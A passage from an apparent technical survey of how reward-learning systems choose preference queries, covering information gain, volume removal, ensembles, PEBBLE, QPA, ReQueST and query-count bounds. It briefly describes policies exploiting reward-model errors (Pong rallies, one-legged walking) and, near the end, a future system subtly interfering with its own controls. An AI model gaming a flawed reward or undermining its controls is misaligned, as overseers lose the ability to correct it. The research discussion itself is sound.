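The answer to the corridor query has an entropy of 0.53 bits if the person is careful or hurried, and 1 bit if the person is indifferent. The average is $(0.53 + 1 + 0.53)/3 = 0.68$, so the information gain is $1 - 0.68 = 0.32$ bits. For identical trajectories, all three entropies are 1, so the gain is $1 - 1 = 0$. The gain for the corridor query can also be computed from how much the answer narrows the belief. Three equally likely reward functions have an entropy of 1.58 bits, and 1.27 bits remain after either answer.

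A system with an ensemble can use something cheaper. Each of its $M$ reward models predicts a chance $p_m$ that the person will pick A, and the score is the variance of these predictions:

$$a_{\text{EV}}(q) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} (p_m - \bar p)^2$$

Christiano and colleagues chose queries this way in 2017. If the three reward functions in the corridor formed an ensemble, the variance would be 0.097 for the original query and zero for a query comparing identical trajectories.

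| Query | Chance of "A" (careful, indifferent, hurried) | Predictive entropy | Volume removal | Ensemble variance | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide or close | 0.88, 0.50, 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.097 | 0.32 |
| The same trajectory twice | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Very wide or very close (differences +6, 0, −6) | 0.998, 0.50, 0.002 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.165 | 0.65 |
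| Pass safely or hit the person (+4, +4, +4) | 0.98, 0.98, 0.98 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |

All four scores are low for the last query, whose answer is obvious, but predictive entropy and volume removal give the first three queries the same score. A query is worth asking when the candidate reward functions predict different answers and each assigns a fairly high probability to its own prediction. Exaggerating the contrast between the trajectories doubles the information gain for the same reason.

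Ensemble variance usually, but not always, ranks questions similarly to information gain. If three reward models assign "A" probabilities of 0.80, 0.50 and 0.20, the variance is 0.060 and the information gain is 0.19 bits. If they assign 0.98, 0.98 and 0.50, the variance drops to 0.051 but the information gain rises to 0.25 bits. In the second case, an answer of "B" is unlikely but would raise the probability of the third model from 0.33 to 0.93, and variance underweights answers that are this close to conclusive.

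### Driving questions made to order

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) popularized volume removal in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*. They wanted to learn how a person would like a car to drive. Their queries were short simulated drives that the system built from scratch. Sadigh's doctoral thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), describes the method in more detail.

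The reward is a weighted sum of features, $R(\xi) = w \cdot \Phi(\xi)$, where $\xi$ is a trajectory and $\Phi(\xi)$ adds up each feature along it. The five features cover staying on the road, staying in lane, speed, heading and distance from another car. Since the scale of the weights is arbitrary, the system keeps $w$ inside a ball of radius 1 and starts with a uniform belief over that ball.

A query begins with a scenario, which fixes the starting positions and everything the other car does. The system then shows two ways in which the person's car could drive through it. What matters for learning is the difference between the feature totals, $\varphi = \Phi(\xi_A) - \Phi(\xi_B)$. All the weights for which the two drives are equally good lie on a plane at right angles to $\varphi$, and the answer makes the weights on one side of the plane less likely. The system looks for the query that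 maximizes

$$\min\left\{\mathbb{E}_w\left[1 - P(A \mid w)\right],\; \mathbb{E}_w\left[1 - P(B \mid w)\right]\right\}$$

subject to the condition that a real car could drive both trajectories. This is the volume removed by the less helpful of the two answers. It leads to the same choice of query as the expected volume, since both are largest when the two answers are equally likely.

The system computes these averages over weights sampled from the belief. The resulting score changes smoothly with the starting state and with the steering and acceleration in each drive, so the system can improve a query in small steps, as in neural network training, and doesn't have to search a list of ready-made queries.

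Sadigh also proves a bound on how much worse the greedy method can be than the best possible strategy. Given $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ times as many questions, the greedy method removes at least $1 - \varepsilon$ times as much volume. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, three times as many questions are enough to remove 95% as much. The proof ignores sampling errors and assumes that the system always finds the best query, which the step-by-step search cannot guarantee. More seriously, the bound measures the volume removed, which can shrink without the robot learning anything. This would happen if every question compared a trajectory with itself, because each answer would still remove half the remaining volume, as fast as any strategy can.

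In the simulated tests, a program with known weights answered the questions. The researchers measured the average cosine of the angle between the weights in the belief and the true weights. This average starts at 0 and reaches 1 when the weights point in the same direction. One comparison method searched a fixed sample of queries for the one that removed the most volume. Another, called non-active, picked a scenario at random, drew two sets of weights from the current belief, and showed the best drive for each.

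That second method is in effect Thompson sampling, a standard way to balance trying new options with using good ones:

$$R_1, R_2 \sim b, \qquad q = \Big(\arg\max_\xi R_1(\xi),\; \arg\max_\xi R_2(\xi)\Big)$$

Drawing two reward functions from the current belief and showing the best behaviour under each avoids having to score candidate questions. It also means the person doesn't have to compare two kinds of failure. But in the corridor example, this method would draw the same reward function twice a third of the time, wasting those questions. With continuous weights, an exact repeat is practically impossible, but the two draws become more alike as the belief narrows, and so do the resulting drives.

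Volume removal with synthesised queries got closer to the true weights than Thompson sampling ($t(1999) = 122.4$) and than the search through a fixed sample ($t(1999) = 35.4$). Both differences were highly significant, though the test statistics do not measure how many questions the method would save. The researchers also let each method choose any difference in features, including those no car could produce. Choosing actively still helped, but synthesis no longer had an advantage over a fixed sample. So its advantage in driving came from the difficulty of covering all possible pairs of drives with a sample.

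The user study tested only whether people could get a reasonable reward function out of the system. Each participant answered 10 questions, and the system started from a reference belief instead of a uniform one. Participants then rated drives based on the learned weights, slightly altered weights and heavily altered weights. They preferred the drive from the learned weights. However, most of them ended up with very similar weights, which Sadigh attributes to the features and the simulator. The study therefore shows that people could use the method, but not that it adapts to the individual. It also did not compare ways of choosing questions.

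### Questions people can answer

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that a query with identical options always gets the highest possible score under volume removal. With $K$ options, that score is $1 - 1/K$. They concluded that volume removal had succeeded in earlier work because the search for the best query usually failed. It stopped at queries that were only locally optimal, and these tended to be informative.

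Even when the options differ, they can be too similar to judge. Suppose a robot is learning how fast to reach for a plate, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be right. To split the range most evenly, it would ask the person to choose between 4.9 and 5.1. A perfect answer would rule out half the speeds, but nobody can see the difference. Information gain avoids such questions without an extra term for easiness, because when a person can't tell the options apart, their answer has high entropy even if the right speed is known. Information gain also takes about as much computation as volume removal.

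Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal on four simulated tasks, including driving, tossing an object into baskets and reaching past obstacles with a Fetch robot arm. They drew 100 random reward functions and simulated people who made mistakes according to the Bradley–Terry model. Learning was faster with information gain on every task, with or without an "about equal" button. The simulated people also gave fewer wrong answers to questions chosen by information gain than to those chosen by volume removal, especially early on, and slightly fewer than to random questions. The button also helped volume removal, because a query with identical trajectories no longer gets the top score when "about equal" is an option.

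Fifteen people then took part in the driving and tossing simulations, and 12 in the experiment with a real Fetch robot. Each participant answered 30 questions per task, 15 from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced each question. After every question, they rated how easy it had been to choose, from 1 to 7.

| What the researchers measured | Driving | Tossing | Fetch robot |
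|---|---|---|---|
| Information-gain questions were easier | $p < 0.005$ | $p < 0.005$ | $p < 0.005$ |
| Fewer pairs that people could not tell apart | $p < 0.05$ | $p < 0.005$ | Not reported as significant |
| People preferred the behaviour learned with information gain | $p < 0.05$ | $p < 0.05$ | Not tested |

The last row matters most, because easy questions are of little use if they teach the robot the wrong thing. Bıyık and colleagues left the real robot out of that comparison because computing its best trajectory would have taken too long. The study is good evidence against volume removal, but none of the participants answered random questions, so it does not show how much people gain from chosen questions over random ones.

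Information gain still depends on the model of how people answer. If the assumed rationality coefficient is too high, the model overestimates how easily people can see a subtle difference, and the robot goes back to asking about 4.9 and 5.1.

#### When to stop

Every question takes the person's time, so Bıyık and colleagues subtract a cost $c(q)$ from the information gain and stop when no query has a positive score. The cost can vary between questions. In their simulations, a query had a lower cost if its two trajectories differed mainly in one feature, which should make the query easier to understand. The designer has to express the cost in bits, and it is hard to convert a person's time into bits. The researchers set the level of the cost by first running the system on 100 simulated users.

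They prove that this rule is optimal for a robot that maximizes information gain. They also give a guarantee like Sadigh's, with information in place of volume. Yet Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues write in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) that no theoretical guarantee is known for information gain. The papers probably conflict because the proof of the guarantee relies on diminishing returns, meaning that a question adds less if it is asked later. That holds on average for a list of questions fixed in advance, but it can fail when the robot chooses each question based on earlier answers.

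For example, suppose the robot starts 80% sure that the person in the corridor is careful, with 10% each for indifferent and hurried. The wide-or-close question is now worth only 0.21 bits. But if the person answers "B", the robot becomes much less sure, and another question of the same kind is worth 0.37 bits. If the stopping rule subtracts 0.22 bits for each question, it would end the session immediately. Asking one question, and a second only if the first answer is "B", would gain 0.02 bits on average after that subtraction. The loss is tiny here, but it shows that a rule based only on the next question can stop too early.

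### Learning only what changes the behaviour

Information gain treats all uncertainty about the reward function as equally worth reducing. Ellis and colleagues argue that this wastes questions when many sets of weights lead to the same behaviour, or when a feature matters in so few situations that its exact weight hardly affects the result.

The classic answer from decision theory is to score a query by how much better the system expects to act once it knows the answer. If $J_R(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ under reward function $R$, and $b_y$ is the belief after answer $y$, the expected value of information is

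$$a_{\text{VOI}}(q) = \mathbb{E}_y\left[\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_{R \sim b_y} J_R(\pi)\right] - \max_\pi \mathbb{E}_{R \sim b} J_R(\pi)$$

Suppose the careful person gives the wide trajectory a reward of +1 and the close one −1, the hurried person gives the opposite, and the indifferent person gives both 0. With equal starting probabilities, either trajectory has an expected reward of 0. After the answer "A", the person is careful with probability 0.59 and hurried with probability 0.08, so swinging wide has an expected reward of $0.59 - 0.08 = 0.51$. By symmetry, passing close has the same expected reward after "B". The question is therefore worth 0.51 units of reward, which the designer can compare directly with the trouble of asking it. If the corridor is so narrow that the robot has to pass close, the question is worth 0, but its information gain is still 0.32 bits.

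This score can be short-sighted too. When the robot is 80% sure that the person is careful, a single "B" is not quite enough to make passing close the better choice. Neither answer would change what the robot does, so the question has a value of zero. Two "B" answers in a row would change it, but a greedy system would never ask the first question. The score also takes a lot of computation, because the formula requires the best policy for every possible answer to every candidate question. With reinforcement learning, each of those policies could take hours to train.

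Nils Wilde, Dana Kulić and Stephen Smith proposed a less demanding score in 2020, based on regret. Take two candidate reward functions, $R_1$ and $R_2$, and let $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ be the best trajectories under each. The maximum-regret method picks the pair with the highest value of

$$a_{\text{MR}}(\xi_1, \xi_2) = b(R_1)\, b(R_2)\left[R_1(\xi_1) - R_1(\xi_2) + R_2(\xi_2) - R_2(\xi_1)\right]$$

and asks the person to choose between $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$. The bracket adds up what would be lost by mistaking $R_1$ for $R_2$ and what would be lost by the opposite mistake. For careful and hurried, this is $2 + 2 = 4$, and multiplying by $\frac13 \times \frac13$ gives 0.44. Careful and indifferent score at most 0.22, because an indifferent person loses nothing either way. Identical trajectories score zero. The questions also tend to be easy for anyone whose reward function is close to one of the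 two, since that person strongly prefers one of the options.

According to Ellis and colleagues, maximum regret finds the best trajectory faster than information gain. But the method has to compute the best trajectory for every reward function it considers, and it suits only designers whose goal is to find the best trajectory. Others may want a reward model that ranks all trajectories correctly, or one that works on a different robot from the one in the questions.

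#### Stating what "close enough" means

Ellis and colleagues let the designer choose an alignment function $f(R, R')$, which is high when two reward functions are the same for the purpose at hand. The best question is then the one after which two reward functions drawn at random from the belief would, on average, be most alike. Computed directly, this would require a new sample from the belief for each possible answer to each query. Bayes' rule turns it into a formula that needs only one sample, drawn from the current belief:

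$$a_f(q) = \sum_y \frac{\mathbb{E}_{R, R' \sim b}\left[P(y \mid q, R)\, P(y \mid q, R')\, f(R, R')\right]}{\mathbb{E}_{R \sim b}\left[P(y \mid q, R)\right]}$$

For example, suppose the corridor robot also plays one of two chimes. People prefer it to pass either wide or close and to play either a high or a low chime, which makes four equally likely reward functions. A question about distance and a question about the chime both involve a reward difference of 2, and each has an information gain of 0.47 bits. But the robot will work in a hospital that has switched the chime off, so the designer sets $f$ to 0 when two reward functions agree about distance and to −1 when they don't. The distance question now scores −0.21, while the chime question scores −0.50, the same as not asking.

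Information gain turns out to be a special case of this formula. Ellis and colleagues tested three other versions, which differ in what they count as alike:

- whether one reward function predicts the choices that the other would make;
- how far apart the two are by EPIC distance, a measure that ignores changes to a reward function that don't affect which policy is best;
- whether the two rank a set of trajectories in the same way and with similar strength.

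In each of three tests, the system asked its questions in one setting and used the reward model in another. The first test used artificial trajectories with 15 features, 10 of which were distributed differently in the second setting. In the second test, a simulated robot arm had to learn where a patient wanted a spoon. The system asked about one model of arm and applied what it learned to another. In the third, it learned writing preferences from comments on a veterinary forum and applied them to a philosophy forum. The new scores beat information gain in all three tests, by up to 85%.

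These are strong results, but the conditions suited the method. All three tests used programs in place of people. Even in the writing test, which used real comments, the tastes were randomly generated weights on measures such as reading difficulty. The tests did not compare the method with asking random questions. On the philosophy forum, the version based on predicted choices was better at producing similar rankings than the version based on rankings, so matching $f$ to the goal did not always give the best result. Ellis and colleagues suggest the greedy approximation may be responsible.

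The larger risk is in choosing $f$, because the designer has to supply examples of the situations the robot will face. If the hospital later switches the chime back on, the robot will have no data on which one people prefer, because the method skipped those questions. Selecting questions by information gain uses some of them on matters that never come up, but this can be reasonable when nobody is sure where the robot will end up. A related problem arises during training, when the policy keeps changing and a question can be informative about behaviour the agent no longer produces.

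### Asking in batches

Choosing one question at a time makes people wait, because the system has to update its belief, draw a new sample from it and search for the next question before the person can continue. Participants in one earlier user study complained about how slow this was. Two people also can't answer at once, since each question depends on the previous answer. The system can solve both problems by choosing a batch of, say, ten questions and updating its belief once, after all ten answers.

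Filling a batch with the ten highest-scoring queries works badly, because small changes to a query barely affect its score, so the top ten are often ten versions of the same question. In the corridor, two wide-or-close questions each have an information gain of 0.32 bits on their own. Once the robot has one answer, the second question adds only 0.20 bits on average, so the pair yields 0.52 bits rather than 0.64. If the person simply repeats their first answer, the second question adds nothing.

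In *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024) start from 500,000 random pairs of trajectories and keep the 200 with the highest information gain. There are about 22 quadrillion ways to choose ten of these, too many to check, so they try several shortcuts. All of the shortcuts treat two queries as similar if their feature-difference vectors $\varphi$ are close together.

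One shortcut sorts the 200 queries into ten clusters and takes the most central member of each. It must take an actual member because there may be no pair of trajectories that produces the cluster's average. A variant clusters only the queries on the outer edge of the set, which spreads the batch further. Another method, successive elimination, finds the two most similar queries, discards the one with less information gain, and repeats until ten are left.

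The most successful method uses a determinantal point process, a probability distribution over sets that favours variety. It needs a matrix $L$ that combines the information gain $g_i$ of each query with the similarity $S_{ij}$ between queries, which is 1 for identical queries and approaches 0 as they get further apart. In its simplest form,

$$L_{ij} = g_i\, S_{ij}\, g_j, \qquad P(\text{batch}) \propto \det(L_{\text{batch}})$$

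For a batch of two, the determinant is $g_1^2\, g_2^2\, (1 - S_{12}^2)$. Two queries worth 0.32 bits each, with a similarity of 0.95, have a determinant of about 0.001. Replacing the second with a query worth 0.25 bits that has a similarity of 0.2 to the first raises the determinant to about 0.006. Finding the batch with the highest determinant is NP-hard, so the system builds one up by repeatedly adding the query that increases the determinant most.

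The researchers compared these methods on five simulated tasks with 100 random reward functions each. The determinantal method learned fastest on all of them except landing a spacecraft, where successive elimination did better. Simply taking the top ten came last overall. The simulated people never made mistakes, which probably made repeated questions look more wasteful than they are, since asking a real person again can catch an error.

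Batch methods took about 3 seconds to choose each question. Choosing one question at a time took 36 seconds per question in the driving task and 146 seconds in a swimming task, and was too slow to test with the Fetch arm. Biyik and colleagues point out that the comparison is not entirely fair, since their batches came from a list of ready-made queries while the slower method synthesised each one. Part of the time saved therefore comes from using a list. The list also gave better questions in the tossing and spacecraft tasks, where the search for synthesised queries often failed. The 2017 finding that synthesis beats a fixed sample may therefore hold only where the search works well or the sample is small.

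The tenth question in a batch can't take account of the first nine answers, and in the driving task, larger batches needed more questions to reach the same accuracy. Biyik and colleagues suggest starting with small batches and enlarging them over time, since early answers change the belief most. The right size also depends on who is answering. Ten annotators working in parallel can answer a batch of ten in the time one answer takes. A single user gains only the shorter wait, and may answer a few questions that earlier answers have already made unnecessary.

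Ten people tried a batch method that used successive elimination with the older volume-removal score, answering 150 questions per task on driving and tossing. The learned driving looked sensible after about 70 questions, and the tossing after about 100. As in 2017, most people's driving preferences came out nearly the same. In the tossing task, where participants could choose which basket to aim for, the system learned clearly different preferences. The similarity in the driving results may therefore be due more to the task than to the method, although these ten people, too, never answered randomly chosen questions for comparison.

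## Asking while the policy is still learning

In the driving and tossing experiments, the system first learned the person's reward function and then used it to plan behaviour. Systems that train a neural network policy usually ask questions while the policy is still learning, which makes the problem different from ordinary active learning.

Settles's pool of newsgroup posts was fixed before learning began. Here, the agent produces the pool as it learns, so a person can compare two good walks only once the robot can nearly walk. Each answer also changes the reward model, which changes the policy and therefore the next candidates.

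Policy training also favours behaviours that the reward model overrates. Suppose 1,000 behaviours are equally good, and the reward model's scores for them have random errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The policy learns the behaviour with the highest score, which is overrated by about 3.2. The same errors would do much less harm in a classifier, because nothing steers its inputs towards the largest errors. The natural defence is to keep showing people what the policy currently does, since overrated behaviours turn up there.

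### Three processes at once

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set out the design that much of the later work modifies. It splits the usual loop into three asynchronous processes: training the policy on the reward model's scores, sending pairs of segments to a person to compare, and refitting the reward model to the answers.

The person sees two clips, each one to two seconds long, and can pick one, call them equal or say "can't tell". The system counts a tie as half a vote for each clip and discards the "can't tell" answers. Longer clips helped the reward model more per clip but less per frame. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was going on, so the researchers looked for the shortest length at which judging time grew in proportion to clip length.

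The reward model is an ensemble, usually of three networks, each trained on its own random sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement. The system puts the networks' outputs on the same scale and averages them. It also assumes that 10% of answers are random guesses. To choose queries, it draws ten times as many pairs as it needs and keeps those on which the networks' predictions vary most. Christiano and colleagues call this method a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing queries at random.

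The timing of the questions matters too. In the robotics tasks, the system collected a quarter of its labels from the untrained policy, so that the reward model was usable from the start. It then asked at a rate proportional to

$$\frac{2 \times 10^6}{T + 2 \times 10^6}$$

where $T$ is the number of steps the agent has taken. The rate falls by half over the first two million steps but never reaches zero, because the policy keeps arriving at behaviour that nobody has judged.

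#### Results with people

The researchers removed other clues about the goal so that the agents would learn only from the comparisons. Simulated robots normally start again when they fall, which reveals that falling matters, so the researchers replaced the restart with a penalty that the agent had to learn about. They also blacked out the score in the Atari games.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 labels from people were enough to nearly match reinforcement learning with the true reward. Labels from people ranged from half as useful as a simulated teacher's to equally useful, depending on the task. The exception was a task with a four-legged robot called Ant, where people did clearly better than the simulated teacher. The researchers had asked them to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which helped. With 1,400 labels from the simulated teacher, the agents did slightly better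 than with the true reward, possibly because the reward model rewarded them earlier, for behaviour that usually leads to success.

The seven Atari games were harder. With a simulated teacher, the method matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong after 3,300 labels. It approached that level more slowly on Seaquest and Qbert, and never reached it on Space Invaders and Breakout, though it improved a lot on both. People gave 5,500 labels per game, and on most games the results were similar to or slightly worse than those with the simulated teacher. On Qbert, the agent trained on people's answers never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. On the racing game Enduro, training on people's answers worked better than training on the true reward. An agent that acts at random rarely overtakes another car, so the true reward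 gives it little to learn from, but people gave credit for any progress towards overtaking.

People took three to five seconds to answer a typical query, and each experiment needed between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. They judged less than 1% of what the agent did. Each result from human labels comes from a single training run, and one of the researchers answered the queries for two of the robotics tasks.

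The researchers also taught behaviours that had no reward function. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 queries in under an hour. Another robot learned from 800 queries to move forward on one leg. In Enduro, an agent learned from about 1,300 queries to keep its car level with the traffic instead of overtaking it.

When the researchers collected all the labels at the start, the results were poor and sometimes strange. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The reward model had captured only part of the goal, and once the policy learned to satisfy that part, nobody was providing new labels to correct the model.

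Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 Atari labels cost about \$36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for one training run cost about \$25. They concluded that reducing the number of labels further was already bringing diminishing returns. That conclusion is fair for paid annotators and a simulated game, but it doesn't apply to someone who has just bought a robot and will not spend five hours comparing clips.

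### PEBBLE: getting more out of each answer

In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) reduced the number of labels mainly by changing the reinforcement learning. Christiano and colleagues had used on-policy algorithms, which learn from experience collected by the current policy and then discard it. These work well with a changing reward model but need a lot of new experience. Off-policy algorithms store past experience in a replay buffer and learn from it repeatedly. But the rewards in the buffer come from earlier versions of the reward model, so the policy would learn from several inconsistent goals at once.

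PEBBLE's solution is to relabel every stored step with a new reward each time the reward model changes. This takes some computation but no human time, and it lets each new answer correct the rewards for all of the agent's stored experience.

The other change concerns the first questions. Before asking anything, the agent spends about 10,000 steps exploring with a reward for reaching unfamiliar states:

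$$r^{\text{int}}(s) = \log \lVert s - s^{(k)} \rVert$$

Here $s^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th nearest state to $s$ in the replay buffer, so the reward is high where the agent has seldom been. This unsupervised pre-training produces varied and fairly coherent movement, which makes the person's first comparison more useful than one between two incoherent movements. It does not teach the agent anything about what the person wants.

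With 1,400 labels from a simulated teacher, PEBBLE performed as well as the same reinforcement learning algorithm trained on the true reward in three walking and running tasks. An updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method had at least as many labels but performed worse than the algorithm it used did when trained on the true reward. PEBBLE also matched training on the true reward in six robot-arm tasks. On the four-legged walking task, relabelling greatly improved performance, and pre-training improved it further.

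Choosing the queries helped less consistently. On the same four-legged task, picking pairs by ensemble disagreement or predictive entropy beat picking them at random, but it did not help on two simpler tasks. These tests did not expose the usual weakness of predictive entropy, because the simulated teacher compared exact rewards and could always tell which segment was better.

Lee and colleagues also acted as the human trainers. They used 200 queries to teach one robot to wave a leg and 50 to teach another to do a backflip, which took 900 in the 2017 work. The two backflip figures are not strictly comparable, since each group decided by eye when the result was good enough. A two-legged robot trained on the benchmark's own reward got the maximum score while walking on only one leg, but learned to use both with 200 answers from a person. Each behaviour took at most an hour of human time, though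 the trainers knew the system better than most users would.

### Questions the policy has no use for

PEBBLE also drew its queries from its replay buffer, which fills up with old behaviour the agent no longer shows. Hu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this is why carefully chosen queries often barely beat random ones. A query can greatly improve the reward model overall and still give no information about the behaviour the policy is trying to improve.

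In one example, an agent has to cross a square from one corner to the other, with only eight queries to learn from. Both random selection and selection by ensemble disagreement mostly picked segments from places the current policy did not visit. When the system asked only about recent segments, the agent learned much faster, even though the learned reward could differ from the true one.

A short calculation gives some support. Suppose that, averaged over the states and actions the current policy visits, the reward model is off by at most $\epsilon$. Suppose also that the algorithm's estimate of long-term value adds an error of at most $\alpha$. Then the estimated value of the policy's actions is off on average by no more than

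$$\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha$$

With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, an error in the reward can grow a hundredfold in the value estimate, so accuracy on the visited states matters a great deal. The bound doesn't depend on accuracy in other states, but it applies only to evaluating the current policy. Finding a better policy also requires some idea of the rewards in states the current one doesn't visit.

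Their method, QPA, makes three changes to PEBBLE:

- It draws queries at random from the most recent trajectories, usually the last ten. It uses a single reward model and does not score the queries.
- Half of the experience from which the policy learns comes from those recent trajectories, and the other half from the whole buffer.
- It cuts each labelled pair into 20 pairs of slightly shorter segments and gives them all the same label.

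The table shows averages and standard deviations over five runs. The PEBBLE runs used ensemble disagreement to select queries. The first four rows give scores, and the last gives the percentage of successful attempts.

| Task (number of labels) | PEBBLE | QPA | Training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking (100) | 389 ± 163 | 803 ± 133 | 949 ± 22 |
| Cheetah running (100) | 521 ± 162 | 653 ± 109 | 812 ± 60 |
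| Four-legged walking (1,000) | 491 ± 301 | 670 ± 302 | 925 ± 20 |
| Humanoid standing (10,000) | 385 ± 124 | 467 ± 32 | 503 ± 86 |
| Robot arm opening a door (3,000) | 80 ± 40 | 84 ± 15 | 100 ± 0 |

The gain on two-legged walking is large, but on several other tasks the results vary too much between runs for five runs to show much. The three changes also make it hard to say how much the choice of queries contributed. Hu and colleagues tested that choice separately by restricting PEBBLE's queries to recent trajectories and changing nothing else, and PEBBLE improved considerably on all three tasks they tried. QPA did worse when 20% or 50% of its queries were drawn from the whole buffer. All the answers came from a simulated teacher.

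Hu and colleagues point out that on-policy methods don't have this problem, because their candidate queries come from the current policy. Misalignment therefore cannot explain why choosing queries by ensemble variance sometimes hurt in the 2017 experiments. Zhou and Biyik did find a similar gap between reward model and policy in their tests, where better predictions of the answers did not lead to better behaviour.

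Another way to narrow the gap is to send the agent towards behaviour that the reward model is unsure about. *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds a bonus to the agent's reward based on the ensemble's uncertainty. The agent then produces the uncertain behaviour itself, without requiring extra answers. Hu and colleagues found that QPA did worse when they removed its algorithm's built-in incentive to explore, so exploring widely helps even if the questions stay close to the current policy.

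Asking only about current behaviour has a drawback that these benchmarks do not measure. Hu and colleagues introduce misalignment with a cartoon in which a robot is trying to learn how to grasp blocks, but the person's answer teaches it not to harm people. They present this as a wasted query. For a robot that shares a room with people, it may be the most valuable answer of the session, and it should come before the robot has hurt anyone.

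### Asking about things that have not happened

To ask about an accident without causing one, the system needs some way to show it. ReQueST, a method from Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, learns a model of the environment and uses it to make up trajectories. Recordings of the agent, or of people, teach the model which states an episode can start from and what each action leads to. The system then looks for the trajectory

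$$\tau^* = \arg\max_\tau \; J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

where $J$ measures how useful the query would be and $p(\tau)$ is how likely the trajectory is according to the learned model. The constant $\lambda$ sets how realistic the query has to be. A low value lets the system show nearly anything, including scenes that make no sense to a person, while a high value keeps it close to what could really happen.

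ReQueST makes four kinds of query. The first maximizes disagreement within an ensemble, and the second uses trajectories unlike any the person has already labelled. The third maximizes predicted reward to show what the policy would do if it trained on the current reward model, so the person can catch an overrated behaviour before the agent learns it. The fourth minimizes predicted reward, which produces dangerous situations for the person to confirm. The person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. Once they are satisfied, the agent plans using the learned environment and reward models.

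The clearest demonstration was a simple navigation task. The agent trained in one corner of a square, near the goal, and then had to start from the opposite corner, next to a trap. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. The comparison methods could collect feedback only on places the agent had reached from its training corner, so they learned nothing about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time. Reddy and colleagues designed the task to bring out this difference, so the large gap isn't surprising.

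A fairer test of the query selection compared ReQueST with random trajectories from the same learned model. The chosen queries led to much better driving in a car-racing game and faster learning in the navigation task. The best value of $\lambda$ depended on the task. The navigation task needed unrealistic queries, because the agent had to be able to "jump" to the trap, but the racing game worked best with only queries that were possible under the learned model. Simulated users gave all the labels, so these tests don't measure whether people can understand the less realistic queries.

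*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma et al., 2022) tested ReQueST with real people. The agent saw a three-dimensional arena through its own camera and had to collect three apples without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors first explored the arena for eight hours each, taking care not to fall, and the system learned its environment model from their recordings. Feedback on 500 random trajectories took another eight hours of work, and feedback on 200 trajectories that the system had optimized for high or low predicted reward took two more. For each trajectory, a contractor drew a curve with the mouse to show how well the agent was doing from moment to moment.

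The resulting agent collected two of the three apples on average. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent collected all three, but even in the best case it fell off the edge more than 900 times before it learned not to. ReQueST had 3 to 20 times fewer falls in total during training, all of them contractors' mistakes while exploring. More careful contractors could have brought the number close to zero. The reward model had help from a hand-written bonus for eating an apple, since the curves only rewarded getting near one.

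Of the 170 hours of human work, 160 went into the environment model and only 10 into feedback about the goal. Even perfect query selection could therefore have saved at most 6% of the total. The agent's performance also stopped improving after about 250 of the 700 curves. ReQueST makes more sense when one environment model can serve many tasks, or when accidents are serious enough to justify the work.

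Rahtz and colleagues also describe where the method may fail. It needs people who can explore safely, and few can do that with a helicopter, for example. It works best when danger increases gradually. A robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor goes from safe to unsafe in an instant, with no intermediate state to warn about. People also have to recognise unsafe states, which they may not be able to do if a future system subtly interferes with its own controls.

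### How many questions theory requires

Several theoretical results take the separation further. The agent first explores without reward, people then answer all the questions, and the agent works out a policy without asking again. People never have to wait for the agent, and the same exploration can serve many goals.

Kong and Yang (2022), in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, proved that such a system can find a nearly optimal policy with a number of queries on the order of

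$$\frac{H\, d^2}{\Delta^2}$$

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. $H$ is the number of steps in an episode and $d$ is the complexity of the model of people's answers, which for a linear model is the number of features. Each query asks whether one action in one state is good or bad. The margin $\Delta$ says how far people are from guessing, so if they are right at least 80% of the time, it is 0.3.

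The bound does not depend on how complicated the environment is or on how close to optimal the policy has to be. The required closeness doesn't matter because every action is assumed to be either good or bad, so once the system has the right label for every action that matters, there is nothing left to refine. The system picks all its questions before hearing any answers. It builds the list by repeatedly adding the state-action pair on which two candidate models could still disagree most while agreeing closely on everything already listed.

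The result covers environments with a limited number of states, or with a particular linear structure. In a small simulation, choosing the queries brought the policy to within 0.02 of optimal after about 70 answers, compared with about 200 without choosing them. The formula is not a useful way to estimate how many questions are needed, because with 100 steps, 10 features and a margin of 0.3, it gives about 111,000 before any constants are included, far more than the 700 labels that were enough in the 2017 robotics tasks.

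For comparisons between whole trajectories, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a bound on the order of

$$\frac{\kappa^2 d^2}{\epsilon^2}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the acceptable loss in return, and the formula leaves out the length of the episode and the size of the features and weights. Again, the number of states and actions doesn't matter. An earlier method for the same setting needed human answers in proportion to the square of the number of states, because it kept people in the loop while it learned how the environment worked. Halving the acceptable loss quadruples the number of questions.

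Their algorithm explores until it can predict the average feature totals $\bar\Phi(\pi)$ that any policy $\pi$ would produce. It then picks pairs of policies that maximize

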